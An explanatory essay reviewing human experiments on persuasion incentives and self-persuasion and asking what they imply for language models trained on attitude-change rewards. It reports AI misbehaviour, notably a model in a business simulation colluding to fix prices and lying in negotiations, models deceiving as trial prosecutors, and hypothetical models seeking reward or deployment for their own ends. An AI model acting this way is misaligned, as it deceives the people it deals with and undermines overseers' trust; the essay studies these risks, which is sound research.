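# What experiments on human persuaders can and cannot show about language models trained to persuade

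## The inference from human persuaders to language models

Persuasion is the attempt to change what another person believes or chooses by communicating with them. Salespeople, trial lawyers and fundraisers do it for a living, and students in debating leagues argue whichever side the organisers assign. All of them have a persuasion incentive, which is anything a person gains by changing someone else's belief or choice, such as a commission, a bonus or a debate win. Psychologists and economists have studied for decades how these incentives affect the speaker. Speakers often move toward privately believing the position they have to argue (self-persuasion), and some slightly distort the truth.

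Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, also persuade people, and developers can train them to get better at it. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, observe that developers now train models for work such as negotiating or running a company, and that this work calls for persuasiveness. Experiments on such training are few and recent, so it is natural to reach for the much larger body of research on people. The reasoning goes like this:

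1. Persuasion incentives change what people say and what they believe.
2. A model faces a similar incentive when a developer trains it on an attitude-change reward, a score that rises with the shift in a listener's belief or attitude after the model's message.
3. The model will therefore acquire similar dispositions, that is, stable tendencies to act in a certain way across situations.

The weak point in the argument from human persuaders to language models is the word "incentive", which means something different for a person than for a model because of how models are trained. The conclusion could still be true.

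### How developers train a language model

A language model is a neural network whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights, that training adjusts. Given some text, the network computes a probability for every word or word fragment that could come next. A program then builds a reply by drawing one word or fragment at a time according to those probabilities.

In pretraining, the first stage of training, an algorithm adjusts the network's weights so that it better predicts each next word in an enormous collection of books, articles, code and forum posts. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, explain why this teaches the network more than grammar. To continue a worked solution to 347 × 28, the network needs some version of the multiplication procedure. To continue a story in which Linda asks her ex-colleague David to recommend her for a job that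 he secretly wants, it needs some representation of what each of them knows and wants.

Supervised fine-tuning continues training the model on the same prediction task, but with a smaller set of chosen examples. A developer who wanted a sales assistant could collect transcripts of good sales calls, and the model would learn to imitate them.

In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own outputs, a program or a second model scores them, and an algorithm changes the weights to make high-scoring outputs more probable. Reinforcement learning is outcome-only if the score depends on the result and not on how it was produced. In preference optimization, the developer instead supplies pairs of outputs with a label for which is better, and the algorithm makes the better one more probable relative to the other. For persuasion, a pair might be two messages on the same topic, with the better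 one being the message that changed readers' views more.

Wei and colleagues provide a concrete case of an attitude-change reward. One model plays the prosecutor in historical trials from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, and another plays a juror. The juror starts with a fixed probability of voting to convict: 0.5 if neutral, 0.1 if stubborn. After three messages from the prosecutor the juror reports a final probability, and the prosecutor's reward is

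reward = final probability − starting probability + 0.1 × format score,

where the format score encourages the model to reason and lay out its claims in the required form. A prosecutor that moves a stubborn juror to 0.8 earns 0.7 plus the small format term. Nothing in the sum measures whether the prosecutor's statements were true.

### A salesperson on commission and a model scored on belief shift

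Suppose a furniture shop tells a new salesperson that she will earn a five percent commission on every sale. She knows about the commission before she speaks to a customer. She can want it, plan around it, or decide that it doesn't justify lying about whether a table is oak.

Unlike the shop, which tells the salesperson about a reward, the training procedure uses a reward to alter the model playing the prosecutor. The model produces a batch of conversations, the program computes a score for each, and the algorithm uses the scores to change the model's weights. This procedure would run the same way if no text the model ever processed mentioned a score. The juror's current probability does appear in the running conversation, and the prosecutor's instructions do set a goal, but they tell the model to seek a conviction without offering it a reward for one.

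Alex Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) builds a general argument on this difference. Reward "chisels" patterns of computation into a network by strengthening whatever led to it, but does not automatically create a desire for reward. Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer if it would reliably choose getting the reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting the reward. A persuasion-trained model like this would rather have someone edit its score than change a listener's mind. Turner thinks training does not produce such agents by default. He grants that training selects for high reward, but it selects just as strongly for everything that reliably goes along with high reward. If jurors always change their minds when the prosecutor sounds certain, then training for belief shift is also training for sounding certain. Selecting for something also need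 not create an agent that pursues it, since evolution selected people for passing on their genes and people do not live to maximise the number of copies.

Turner's essay is about a particular family of reinforcement-learning algorithms. He said that starting from a pretrained language model changes the initial computations in a way he had not yet tried to analyse. A pretrained network has already been trained on a great deal of text about commissions, bonuses and people who pursue them. It could in principle represent the fact that something is scoring it, and reinforcement could then strengthen reasoning based on that fact too.

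People also learn by reinforcement, as Turner stresses, so the contrast is not absolute on the human side either. A salesperson with ten years' experience has habits that past sales have strengthened, including some she has never noticed, which makes her a fair comparison for a trained model. A laboratory volunteer who gives a speech ten minutes after hearing about a bonus is a poor comparison, because any change in those ten minutes comes from knowing about the bonus or from the work of arguing, and hardly at all from a long history of rewarded attempts.

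The closest equivalent to that volunteer is a model whose prompt (the text it receives before it answers) assigns it a side or a goal, with no change to its weights. Marks and colleagues mention an example, a simulation in which Claude Opus 4.6 was told to run a business for maximum profit. The model colluded with other sellers to fix prices and lied in negotiations to cut its costs. Much of the laboratory evidence on people therefore applies more directly to models instructed to persuade than to models trained to do so.

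### Asking a model what it believes

Testing whether persuaders come to believe their own case requires a measure of belief separate from what they say while persuading. With people, researchers ask what they believe outside the persuasive task and give them a reason to be accurate, often money for correct answers. The answer is called the elicited belief. With a model, researchers can ask the question in a new conversation and instruct the model to answer truthfully.

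One of the trials Wei and colleagues use is that of Francis Smith, who was accused in January 1804 of murdering Thomas Millwood in Hammersmith, where rumours of a ghost had alarmed the public for weeks. The model has to judge the claim that no one reported seeing a phantom on the night of January 3rd. In the Direct Ask version, it receives the case background and the evidence on record and answers true or false. In the in-role version, it receives the conversation up to just before the claim, and then a judge interrupts and demands a truthful answer for the court record. Wei and colleagues count it as deception if the model rejects a claim it made as prosecutor, and as hallucination if it accepts the false claim as fact.

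It is less clear whose belief such an answer expresses. Marks and colleagues distinguish the network from the character whose lines it writes, as one would distinguish an author from a character in a story. If a character says that water boils at 50°C, the author may have made the character wrong on purpose or may believe it too. Likewise, when a model gives a false answer, the network may represent the fact correctly but write a character who gets it wrong, or it may represent the fact incorrectly. An elicited belief is therefore best treated as what the model outputs when asked under particular conditions, and researchers need to report those conditions with the answer.

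### Outcome, mechanism and scope

The claim that a model will acquire "similar dispositions" combines several claims, and evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the others.

Transfer of outcome means that models show the same behaviour as people. For example, the outcome transfers if people fabricate more when they earn a commission and a model fabricates more after training on an attitude-change reward. Fabrication here means making a factual claim to persuade that has no support in the evidence the speaker was given. Transfer of mechanism means that the behaviour also has the same cause. The mechanism would not transfer if a salesperson invented facts because she wanted the money and expected not to get caught, while the model did so only because messages with invented facts scored well. Transfer of scope concerns how far the behaviour spreads. A lawyer who overstates a client's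 case in court may be scrupulous on a tax return, but a model that fabricates as a prosecutor may or may not also fabricate when someone asks it for medical advice.

How an incentive produces deception matters in practice because it determines when and where the deception occurs. A salesperson who lies to earn a commission loses her reason to lie when the commission is removed. A language model's reward also disappears when training ends, but the changes it made to the weights remain when the model is put into use. Alex Mallen makes the related point in *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* that nearly identical behaviour during training can lead to radically different behaviour afterwards, depending on what motivated it.

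### Two reasons to expect transfer

One reason for the inference is that similar pressures select similar behaviour. A shop keeps the staff who sell, just as training to persuade reinforces the patterns of output that shift beliefs. If exaggeration works on listeners, both processes will tend to favour it. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) states the general principle that an AI system is likely to end up with the patterns of computation whose behaviour causes those patterns to be selected.

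This is a reasonable argument that the outcome would transfer from human persuaders to language models, provided the two face similar pressures. A shop assistant has to think about returning customers, reputation and consumer law, but the exchange with the simulated juror ends after three messages.

The argument gives much weaker support for the claim that the same mechanism operates in human persuaders and models, and Mallen and Shlegeris show why. They describe three different kinds of motivation that would all earn the highest reward in training. Applied to persuasion, one model might pursue a high score for its own sake. Another might have some long-term goal and persuade well so that its developer deploys it. A third might have no overall aim, only habits that happen to work on jurors, such as sounding certain or citing figures. Only the third looks much like the veteran salesperson,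 and none of them requires the model to believe its own case.

The other reason is that models learn from human text. In *Persona selection model*, a summary for general readers, Anthropic, which makes Claude, reports that human-like behaviour appears to be the default and that the company would not know how to train an assistant that did not behave this way. Marks and colleagues give examples of behaviour that no one would have trained for on purpose. Claude, explaining why humans crave sugar, writes of "our ancestors" and "our bodies". A Claude model running a vending business told a customer that it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. A model trained on so much writing by and about people has presumably learned how salespeople talk, including dishonest ones. It may also have learned which traits tend to go together in a character, which would give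 some support to transfer of scope.

Training on human text is less likely to reproduce the finding about private belief in a language model, because the text records what persuaders wrote far more often than what they privately thought. A model could copy the tone of a convinced advocate without any change in its elicited belief.

There are also general reasons for caution in likening language models to human persuaders. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) argues for understanding language models through the problem that shaped them, predicting the next word of internet text, and warns that a mismatch between that problem and the task at hand can have significant consequences. Models that can handle advanced mathematics have stated that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. Marks and colleagues attribute such errors to a network that is attempting a human-like character but lacks the ability to portray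 it successfully. Even if they are right, human psychology would not predict the system's mistakes. Joe Carlsmith, in *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be*, argues that the less human-like a system's motivations are, the harder it is for people to foresee how they will apply in a given case.

The two reasons also cannot simply be added together. Mallen and Shlegeris treat pretraining as something like a prior, a starting tendency that selection then changes. They think current models stay fairly close to it, partly because many high-scoring tricks never occur during training and so are never reinforced. They expect imitation to matter less as developers apply more reinforcement learning. So the longer a developer trains a model on an attitude-change reward, the less we can infer from its resemblance to the people in its training text, and the more the inference depends on how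 closely the reward matches the pressures on human persuaders.

### The general case for learning from people

This inference draws on a broader argument for using humans as evidence about AI, which Alex Turner and Quintin Pope made in 2022. They were writing about AI alignment, the effort to give AI systems the goals their developers intend, and used the example of building a machine that cares about diamonds. Earlier work had approached this problem through idealised mathematical agents. Turner and Pope pointed out that some people already care about diamonds. Whatever process produced that concern is real and has a complete causal explanation, even if nobody knows it yet, and no speculative design comes with the same guarantee. They also expected the values of the first highly capable AI systems to form in a way much closer to learning within a human lifetime than to anything in the idealised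 models.

Turner and Pope's argument supports the inference from human persuaders to language models less than it may seem to. They wanted to understand the mechanism by which people come to value something, including which experiences and internal rewards are involved and in which order. They said explicitly that they did not want to treat people as a data point and extrapolate from it. By that standard, the finding that debaters come round to their assigned side is only a starting point. Researchers still have to find out what in the debater produces the change, and then look for a counterpart in the training of a model.

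Steven Byrnes (2025), in *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions*, agrees that a mechanism is needed but reaches a less encouraging answer. He finds the existing accounts unsatisfying, including shard theory, the account of value formation that Turner and Pope later developed. In his view, much of human decency depends on an innate part of the brain's reward system, which he calls Approval Reward. It makes people feel good when someone whose attention they have is pleased with them, and it extends to imagined audiences, so people take pride in following a norm even when nobody is watching. Standard reinforcement-learning agents lack this because their rewards respond to outward behaviour, not thoughts. Byrnes argues that a robot rewarded whenever it visibly follows the rules will learn to want to be noticed following them.

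If Byrnes is right, a volunteer who can earn a bonus by lying is tempted by the money but also restrained by the discomfort of being a liar. The amount of lying that researchers record reflects both. Rewarding a model for changing people's attitudes gives it the incentive without the discomfort, so the human results could understate how much the same incentive would make a model lie.

Byrnes makes an exception for language models, which have learned so much by imitating people that they show some of the behaviour typical of Approval Reward. He takes no side ("Beats me") in the dispute over whether that behaviour is sturdy or will break down as the models grow more powerful, partly because he does not expect language models to lead to human-level AI. But this is the key question for a model trained to persuade. Such a model starts with a copy of the human reluctance to lie, of unknown strength,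 and a reward based only on outcomes does nothing to preserve it.

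## Experiments on people who are paid or assigned to persuade

A salesperson who thinks highly of a product may have come to like it by selling it, or may have taken the job because she already liked it. A survey of salespeople can't separate these explanations, but an experiment can. Experimenters randomly choose who gets an incentive to persuade, or which side each person argues, and then measure what everyone privately believes. If the groups' beliefs differ by more than chance would produce, the incentive or the assignment caused the difference.

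### Convincing strangers of a high test score

*Deception and Self-Deception* (Schwardmann and van der Weele, 2017) describes an experiment in Munich in which 288 people took a short intelligence test in anonymous groups of four. Half of them, the contestants, then learned that four other participants would interview them. Each contestant would earn €15 if one of these interviewers, picked at random, rated them among the top two of their group. The other half heard nothing about interviews. Before the interviews, everyone privately stated the probability that they were in the top two.

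To encourage honest answers, the experimenters offered a €3 prize. Suppose Anna says she has a 60 percent chance of being in the top two, and the computer then draws a percentage at random. If it draws 70, she plays a lottery with a 70 percent chance of winning the prize, a better chance than she gave herself. If it draws 50, she bets on her test score and wins the prize if she is in the top two. If she overstated her chances, she would sometimes bet on her score when the lottery was better, and if she understated them, she would sometimes play the lottery when her score was the better bet, so she does best by giving her real estimate. The instructions also stressed that no other participant would ever see the estimate.

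Two of every four people are in the top two, so accurate beliefs would average 50 percent. The control group averaged 57.8 percent and the contestants 62.0 percent. Both groups were overconfident, and the prospect of the interviews added about four points. That difference only just reached the usual threshold for statistical significance, and it misses the threshold without one member of the control group who estimated 5 percent. But a follow-up with 400 new participants found a larger difference, 60.8 against 54.4 percent, so the result doesn't depend on that one person.

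The contestants' beliefs shifted before they had argued for anything. They had only learned that a chance to earn money by persuading was coming.

The second half of the experiment tested whether confidence helped contestants persuade. The computer showed each contestant a coloured ball as a hint about their performance. People in the top two had a 75 percent chance of seeing a black ball, and everyone else had a 25 percent chance. Some contestants therefore got misleadingly good or bad news by luck, which let the experimenters change confidence without changing ability. In the interviews, each contestant spoke one sentence stating the probability that they were in the top two. When the luck of the draw raised a contestant's private belief by ten points, their evaluation rose by about three points, and about nine tenths of that effect remained after accounting for the number the contestant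 stated. But when interviewers had first taken a short tutorial on detecting lies, the estimated effect was negative and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

*Strategically delusional* (Soldà, Ke and colleagues, 2019) tested written persuasion instead. The researchers gave 600 Americans an online test of 30 general-knowledge questions. Half of the participants first estimated their own score, with bonuses of $1 or $2 for the more accurate estimates, and then wrote an essay to convince reviewers that they had done well. The other half wrote the essay first. Participants did not know about the second task until they had finished the first.

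The people who wrote the essay first believed they had answered about 0.65 more questions correctly than the other group did, although their actual scores were slightly lower (23.8 against 23.9). They also thought they had beaten 73 percent of the other participants, while the other group's estimate was 70 percent. These differences are small, and the design can't separate the effect of wanting to persuade from the effect of having just written a one-sided essay.

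When Soldà and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with 100 students in a laboratory, the essay-first group again gave higher estimates, by 1.7 questions, but this difference was not statistically significant. The gap between estimated and actual scores was significantly larger in the essay-first group, by 2.8 questions, but about 1.1 of those questions came from that group happening to do worse on the test, and only the remaining 1.7 came from their higher estimates.

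### Choosing what to find out

People who have to persuade may also look for different information. Soldà and colleagues let some participants pick ten of their test answers and find out whether they were right. In the online experiment, about 80 percent of the answers picked by people whose first task was to persuade were right, compared with 67 percent for people whose first task was to be accurate.

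The online persuaders had got about 80 percent of the whole test right, so the feedback they chose was a fair sample. The group paid for accuracy instead checked the answers it was unsure of, which is sensible under that incentive. Online, the persuasion incentive mostly removed a reason to check doubtful answers. In the laboratory, however, the questions the persuaders chose made them look about 12 percentage points better than their real score, while the accuracy group's choices made it look about 5 points worse. Soldà and colleagues had also predicted that beliefs would diverge more when people could choose their own feedback, but they found no clear evidence of this.

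*Self-deception facilitates interpersonal persuasion* (Smith, Trivers and von Hippel, 2017) provides a clearer case of selective searching. According to Scientific American's *Living a Lie*, 306 people had to write a persuasive speech about a fictional man named Mark, with a bonus that depended on how well it worked. Some had to make him seem likable, some had to make him seem unlikable, and the rest could convey whatever impression they formed. They learned about Mark from a series of short videos, which they could stop watching at any break. Some viewers first saw him returning a wallet and recycling, and then catcalling and punching a friend. Others saw the bad behaviour first.

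People who had to present Mark as likable stopped watching sooner if the flattering videos came first. They also ended up with a better opinion of him, and other participants found their essays more convincing. People who had to present him as unlikable did the reverse. So part of the shift in belief in this experiment comes from what people decided not to watch. A persuader who receives all the evidence in advance and has to read it cannot stop early in this way.

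### Advisers on commission

In the experiments on test scores, people had to make a case for themselves, whereas an adviser on commission has to recommend something to someone else, which is closer to the furniture salesperson's situation. Chen and Gesche (2016), in *Persistent bias in advice-giving*, had people recommend one of three gambles to a client who didn't know the odds. Gamble A was so risky that few people would want it for themselves. One group of advisers could earn a small bonus by recommending A, and the control group could not.

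More than half of the advisers with the bonus recommended A, while almost nobody in the control group did. The advisers then chose a gamble for themselves, with no bonus attached. According to *Removing Commissions Does not Restore Impartial Advice* (2016), Chen and Gesche's summary of the work, slightly under 10 percent of the control group picked A, and advisers who had earlier received the bonus were almost three times as likely to. Finally, the advisers advised a second client, again without a bonus. The bonus group recommended A in 30 percent of cases, and the control group almost never did.

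Some of the advisers kept giving the advice they had once been paid to give, and even took it themselves, so ending a commission may not end its effect on a salesperson's advice. Chen and Gesche think these advisers wanted to avoid seeing themselves as corruptible, and warn that a ban on commissions may take considerable time to improve financial advice. Trained models are similar in this respect, because their behaviour can also continue after the reward ends.

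The resemblance has limits. The experiment involved only 99 people. The second client faced the same three gambles as the first, so the result is evidence only that bias carries over to a nearly identical decision shortly afterwards. There was also no sign that dishonesty escalates. The share recommending A fell from more than half to 30 percent when the bonus disappeared, and because the bonus was available only once, the experiment can't show what repeated bonuses would do.

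It also matters when advisers learn about their commission. Gneezy and colleagues (2020) varied whether advisers learned about it before or after they reviewed an investment. Saccardo and Serra-Garcia (2023), in *Enabling or Limiting Cognitive Flexibility?*, followed up with a series of experiments on 9,323 advisers, using a game simple enough to calculate the exact cost of bad advice.

The adviser recommends product A or product B. Product A pays the client $2 with probability 0.6, or $1.20 on average. Product B is equally likely to be good, paying $2 with probability 0.8, or bad, paying $2 with probability 0.4. The adviser sees one random draw from B, which is either $2 or $0, and earns a 15-cent commission for recommending one particular product. Suppose the commission is for B and the draw is $0. The probability that B is bad rises from one half to three quarters, because a bad product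 produces a $0 draw three times as often as a good one. B is then worth $1.00 on average, so an adviser who recommends it earns 15 cents and costs the client an average of 20 cents compared with A.

Saccardo and Serra-Garcia found that advisers in this position were more likely to recommend the better product if they saw the draw before they learned which product paid the commission. The order made no difference when the better product also paid the commission. Every adviser knew both facts before making a recommendation, so the order must have affected how they weighed the evidence. Their stated beliefs fit this explanation. When the draw went against their commission, advisers' estimates of B's quality stayed closer to fifty-fifty, as though they had partly ignored the draw.

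In the main experiment, advisers could choose which piece of information came first. To guard against their own bias, 30 percent gave up 5 cents, a third of the commission, to see the evidence first, but 41 percent gave up the same amount to see the commission first. The experimenters granted these choices only some of the time, so they could separate the effect of the order from differences between the advisers who chose each one. Among advisers who got the order they wanted, those who saw the commission first recommended the commissioned product 19 to 20 percentage points more often when it was worse for the client. The gap disappeared among advisers who got the opposite of what they wanted. Apparently, wanting to be biased did not skew advisers' recommendations unless they also saw the commission first.

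These results suggest an easy check for models instructed to persuade. Researchers can give a model the evidence either before or after telling it which side to argue, then compare the beliefs they elicit in each case. The results are less informative about fabrication, because an adviser who recommends a bad product has given self-serving advice but hasn't made up a fact.

This is some of the strongest evidence on commissions because so many people took part, though nearly all of it comes from short online games with small payments. Saccardo and Serra-Garcia also tried stakes 10 and 100 times as large and found no significant change in the effect of the order, but those versions had only 275 and 110 advisers. In *Enabling or Limiting Cognitive Flexibility?*, Lai, Wang and Yang (2026) have registered a laboratory replication with several rounds per person, due to finish in February 2027.

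### Debaters with randomly assigned sides

Competitive debating tournaments allow a test outside the laboratory because they already assign sides at random. In *Self-Persuasion*, Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021) studied four international tournaments, first in Munich and Rotterdam in 2019 and then online with organisers in Amsterdam and London. The 473 debaters came from 58 countries, averaged more than two years' experience, and argued 19 different motions.

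At the start of a round, the debaters learned the motion and whether they would argue for or against it. They had 15 minutes to prepare and couldn't do any research. They answered a survey just before the first speech, debated for about an hour, and answered another survey before the judges announced the result.

The surveys asked debaters to do three things. First, they gave the probability that a factual statement related to the motion was true. For a motion regretting the European Union's introduction of freedom of movement, the statement was that more than 35 percent of British people surveyed in 2018 thought the Schengen Area had more disadvantages than advantages for the UK. Second, they gave the probability that the proposition would win most of the debates on the same motion in other rooms. Their own debate was excluded, so the question was about the strength of the case rather than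 their own skill. Third, they divided up to €10 between a neutral charity and one connected to the motion, such as a group campaigning for free movement.

Before the tournament, future proposition and opposition speakers had the same factual beliefs on average. After 15 minutes of preparation, speakers rated facts that helped their own side as more likely, and the two sides' beliefs differed by 7.2 percentage points. Their confidence about the other rooms differed by 5.9 points. Their donations differed by about a tenth of a step on a nine-step scale, which was not statistically significant.

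The debaters' views did not converge after an hour of hearing the other side. The gap in factual beliefs narrowed to 5.1 points and the gap in confidence widened to 7.9, but neither change was statistically significant. The donation gap grew to a fifth of a step and became statistically significant. Debaters had listened to their opponents, since those in the online tournaments could list more arguments for the other side after the debate (3.5 on average) than before (2.8). When Schwardmann and colleagues repeated the original factual questions at the end of the qualifying rounds on the second day, the gap was still 80 percent as large as right after the debates.

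The design addresses some obvious objections. A laboratory volunteer might assume that the experimenter gave her a side because it was correct, but debaters know that their sides are assigned at random. Only 19 percent of the debaters came close to guessing the study's purpose, and excluding those debaters did not shrink the effect. Until the final survey, debaters answered a different factual question each time, so they couldn't repeat an earlier answer to look consistent.

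The effects varied widely between motions. On a motion about hiring private military companies to fight terrorism, the gap in factual beliefs was more than three times the average, yet speakers were slightly less confident in their own side than their opponents were. On a motion about seizing empty homes during housing shortages, the factual gap went in the opposite direction. Schwardmann and colleagues found no reliable relationship between how much a motion shifted one measure and how much it shifted another. An experiment with a single topic and a single question could therefore have found a large effect or none, and so could a test of a language model on a single trial or policy.

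### How large the effects are

Researchers compare experiments with different scales by dividing each effect by the standard deviation, a measure of how much people's answers vary. On this scale, the gap between the two sides of a debate was 0.26 for factual beliefs and 0.23 for confidence. Schwardmann and colleagues reviewed earlier laboratory studies and found an average effect of 0.87. Across their own three measures combined, the effect among debaters was about 21 percent as large.

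Their review includes several older laboratory experiments on bargaining. Thompson and Loewenstein (1992) had people negotiate a wage as either the union or the employer. Loewenstein and colleagues (1993) assigned people to opposite sides of a lawsuit and found that the two sides' ideas of a fair settlement differed by $17,710. Babcock and colleagues (1995) had everyone read the same case and compared pairs who learned their roles before reading it with pairs who learned them afterwards.

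| Study | What differed between the groups | Money for accuracy or own choice | Effect in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson and Loewenstein | Union or employer | No | 0.78 |
| Loewenstein and colleagues | Side of the lawsuit | No | 0.83 and 1.09 |
| Babcock and colleagues | Role known before or after reading | Yes | 0.93 and 1.09 |
| Chen and Gesche | Bonus or no bonus | Yes | 1.15 |
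| Gneezy and colleagues | Timing of the commission | No | 1.52 |
| Schwardmann and van der Weele | Interviews announced or not | Yes | 0.31 |
| Soldà and colleagues | Persuasion or accuracy first | Yes | 0.11 |
| Schwardmann and colleagues | For or against the motion | Yes | 0.26, 0.23 and 0.05 |

The two largest numbers in the table appear to be mistakes. Both come from yes-or-no outcomes, where the standard deviation can be calculated from the share of people who say yes. In Chen and Gesche's experiment, just under 10 percent of one group and about 27 percent of the other chose the risky gamble for themselves. The standard deviation is therefore about 0.39, and the difference of 17 percentage points is about 0.45 standard deviations. Dividing instead by the variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, gives the table's figure of 1.15. The same correction reduces the figure for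 Gneezy and colleagues from 1.52 to about 0.72. With both corrections, the laboratory average falls to 0.70, and the effect among debaters rises from 21 to about 26 percent of that average.

These numbers are also not directly comparable. Debaters on opposite sides move in opposite directions, so the gap between them is the sum of two shifts. If both sides move equally, each debater's factual beliefs shift by only about 0.13 standard deviations. Schwardmann and van der Weele compared people who had an incentive with people who had none, so their 0.31 is the shift of one group, as is the 0.11 that Soldà and colleagues found. Each debater's shift is therefore about the same as that of the people who wrote essays about their test scores, and less than half that of the people preparing for an interview.

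The largest effects also come from some of the oldest and smallest studies. Thompson and Loewenstein had 40 participants, and Babcock and colleagues had 94. Schwardmann and colleagues knew of an exact replication for only one of the laboratory studies, the experiment by Babcock and colleagues. That replication, by Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), found effects of 0.65 and 0.39 where the original had 1.09 and 0.93, about half as large on average. Small studies are more likely to get published if their results are striking, so other early estimates may well shrink too if replicated. The evidence for self-persuasion is good, but a researcher looking for it in a language model should expect a shift of a few percentage points and collect enough answers to detect it.

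### What a biased answer costs

The debating study is reputed to show that self-persuasion persists despite strong incentives to be accurate. According to its abstract, the effect is robust to a tenfold increase in those incentives. The strength of this evidence depends on how much money a debater loses by giving a biased answer, which can be calculated from the payment rule.

A debater who reports a probability of *r* percent for a statement wins a prize with probability

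1 − (*R* − *r*/100)²,

where *R* is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. Suppose the debater's honest belief is *p* and the reported probability is *q*, both written as numbers between 0 and 1. The statement turns out to be true with probability *p* and false with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected chance of winning is

1 − *p*(1 − *q*)² − (1 − *p*)*q*² = 1 − *p*(1 − *p*) − (*q* − *p*)².

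The debater controls only the last term, which is zero when the report matches the belief. The expected loss from a biased report is therefore the prize multiplied by the square of the error.

The prize at the first two tournaments was €30. The two sides differed by about 7 points, so if each moved equally far from a neutral view, a typical debater was off by 3.5 points, or 0.035. Squaring this gives about 0.0012, and multiplying by €30 gives a loss of just under 4 cents. Small errors cost very little, but the loss grows with the square of the error, so an error of 10 points costs 30 cents and one of 50 points costs €7.50.

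Shading a single answer cost even less than 4 cents on average, because the organisers paid out only one of each debater's reports at these tournaments, chosen at random. Debaters made two such reports before every debate and took part in at least four rounds, which brings the expected cost per answer below half a cent. Exaggerating cost similarly little under the procedure that Schwardmann and van der Weele used in Munich. If the computer is equally likely to draw any percentage, exaggerating by 4.2 points under a €3 prize has an expected cost of about a quarter of a cent.

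At the online tournaments, the prize for each question was either €5 or €50. A 3.5-point error cost 0.6 cents with the smaller prize and 6 cents with the larger one. The bias persisted with the larger prize, but this is weak evidence that it is stubborn, because people would have saved only 6 cents by giving it up.

Schwardmann and colleagues got a much higher estimate of the cost by comparing the debaters with the tournament's judges, who answered the same questions but had no side to argue. The judges had a 69.3 percent chance of winning the prize and the debaters about 65.5 percent. By this estimate, bias cost debaters about 19 cents of a €5 prize and €2 of a €50 prize, and €2 is enough to care about.

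The estimates can differ so much because the payment rule squares errors. The 4-cent figure assumes that everyone shifted by the same small amount. If instead one debater in ten shifted by 35 points and the rest didn't move, the average shift would still be 3.5 points, but the average cost would be 37 cents. Four cents is therefore the minimum average cost for a shift of that average size. The comparison with judges probably overstates the cost of bias. Judges are often more experienced and weren't about to give a speech, so they may have known more or answered more carefully. Bias would have to cause typical errors of about 19 points to explain the whole difference between the groups.

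The results of the tenfold increase are also less precise than the word "robust" suggests. With the larger prize, the gap in factual beliefs was 0.6 points wider, but the margin of error runs from about 5 points narrower to 7 points wider, so the data can't rule out that the larger prize removed around two thirds of the bias. The gap in confidence fell by nearly half, from 9.0 to about 5.0 points, but this change wasn't statistically significant either. The body of the paper is more careful than the abstract and reports no clear evidence that incentives had an effect.

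Paying for accuracy is still useful in these experiments because it gives people some reason to think and no reason to exaggerate. But it can only correct a bias that people are able to notice. A debater who sincerely believes the convenient answer expects to earn the most by reporting it, however large the prize, unless the prize makes her reconsider. And if an inaccurate answer loses her only a little money, the payment can't distinguish her from a debater who knows better and shades her answer to help her team. There is better evidence that the debaters believed what they reported: the shift lasted until the next day, after they had taken part in at least one unrelated debate.

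### Professionals and practice

Practice could either strengthen self-persuasion or teach people to guard against it. The debating tournaments provide some evidence, because participants ranged from relative newcomers to people who had reached the late rounds of major competitions. The two sides' factual beliefs differed by 10 points among debaters with less than the median experience, and by about 4 among the more experienced half. The gap was similarly smaller among debaters with more past successes. But experienced debaters were as overconfident as newcomers about the strength of their assigned side.

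This matters for the comparison with models because experienced debaters, like experienced salespeople, have been rewarded many times for persuading. If reward for winning arguments steadily distorted people's factual beliefs, veterans should show the largest gap, but they show a smaller one. The comparison between debaters isn't a clean experiment, though, because people who are good at separating their role from their beliefs may be more likely to stay in debating. Veterans may also know more facts, which leaves less room for bias.

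Knowing about the bias doesn't seem to remove it. The judges at the online tournaments, who were experienced members of the same community, predicted a gap in factual beliefs of about 10 points, and the actual gap was 8. Their prediction for confidence was almost exactly right. The debaters had presumably seen the same bias in people around them for years.

In Saccardo and Serra-Garcia's experiments, 712 of the advisers said they worked in finance, insurance or law. When the choice was free, 55 percent of them chose to see the evidence before their commission, compared with 45 percent of ordinary online participants. The professionals did somewhat better, but almost half still chose to learn their commission first. The experimenters couldn't verify anyone's occupation.

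The most informative evidence from outside experiments is how professionals invest their own money. Linnainmaa and colleagues (2018), cited by Schwardmann and colleagues, found that financial advisers privately invest in the same underperforming funds that earn them sales commissions. Cheng and colleagues found that people in the sales departments of mortgage companies did worse with their own property investments during the housing bubble than other employees did. An adviser who only pretended to believe in a fund probably wouldn't buy it for a personal account. But these people weren't randomly assigned to their jobs. Some may have gone into sales because they were already optimistic, and an adviser who likes a fund will both buy it and recommend it, with or without a commission.

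## Theories of why people come to believe what they argue

A financial adviser who believes her own pitch and buys the same poor fund she sells to her clients would do better to collect the commission and invest her savings elsewhere. Some theorists think her belief makes up for this loss by making her more convincing. Others think it doesn't benefit her and is only a side effect of preparing a one-sided case or of wanting to feel honest.

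### Believing a falsehood to tell it better

The biologist Robert Trivers proposed in 1976 that people deceive themselves in order to deceive others. Self-deception here means holding a biased belief because it is useful, despite available evidence for a more accurate one. If animals often gain by deceiving one another, natural selection will favour animals that spot deception, which in turn favours deceivers who are unaware that they are deceiving.

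Trivers later developed the idea with the psychologist William von Hippel. The argument that von Hippel and Trivers make in *The evolution and psychology of self-deception* (2011) has four premises:

1. Listeners can often tell that someone is lying, from cues the liar gives off without meaning to.
2. Lying takes mental effort.
3. People punish a liar they have caught more harshly than someone who made an honest mistake.
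4. A speaker who believes a falsehood gives off no cues of lying, spends no effort on hiding the truth and, if the falsehood comes out, has only made a mistake.

Selection would therefore favour people who tend to believe the falsehoods they gain by spreading.

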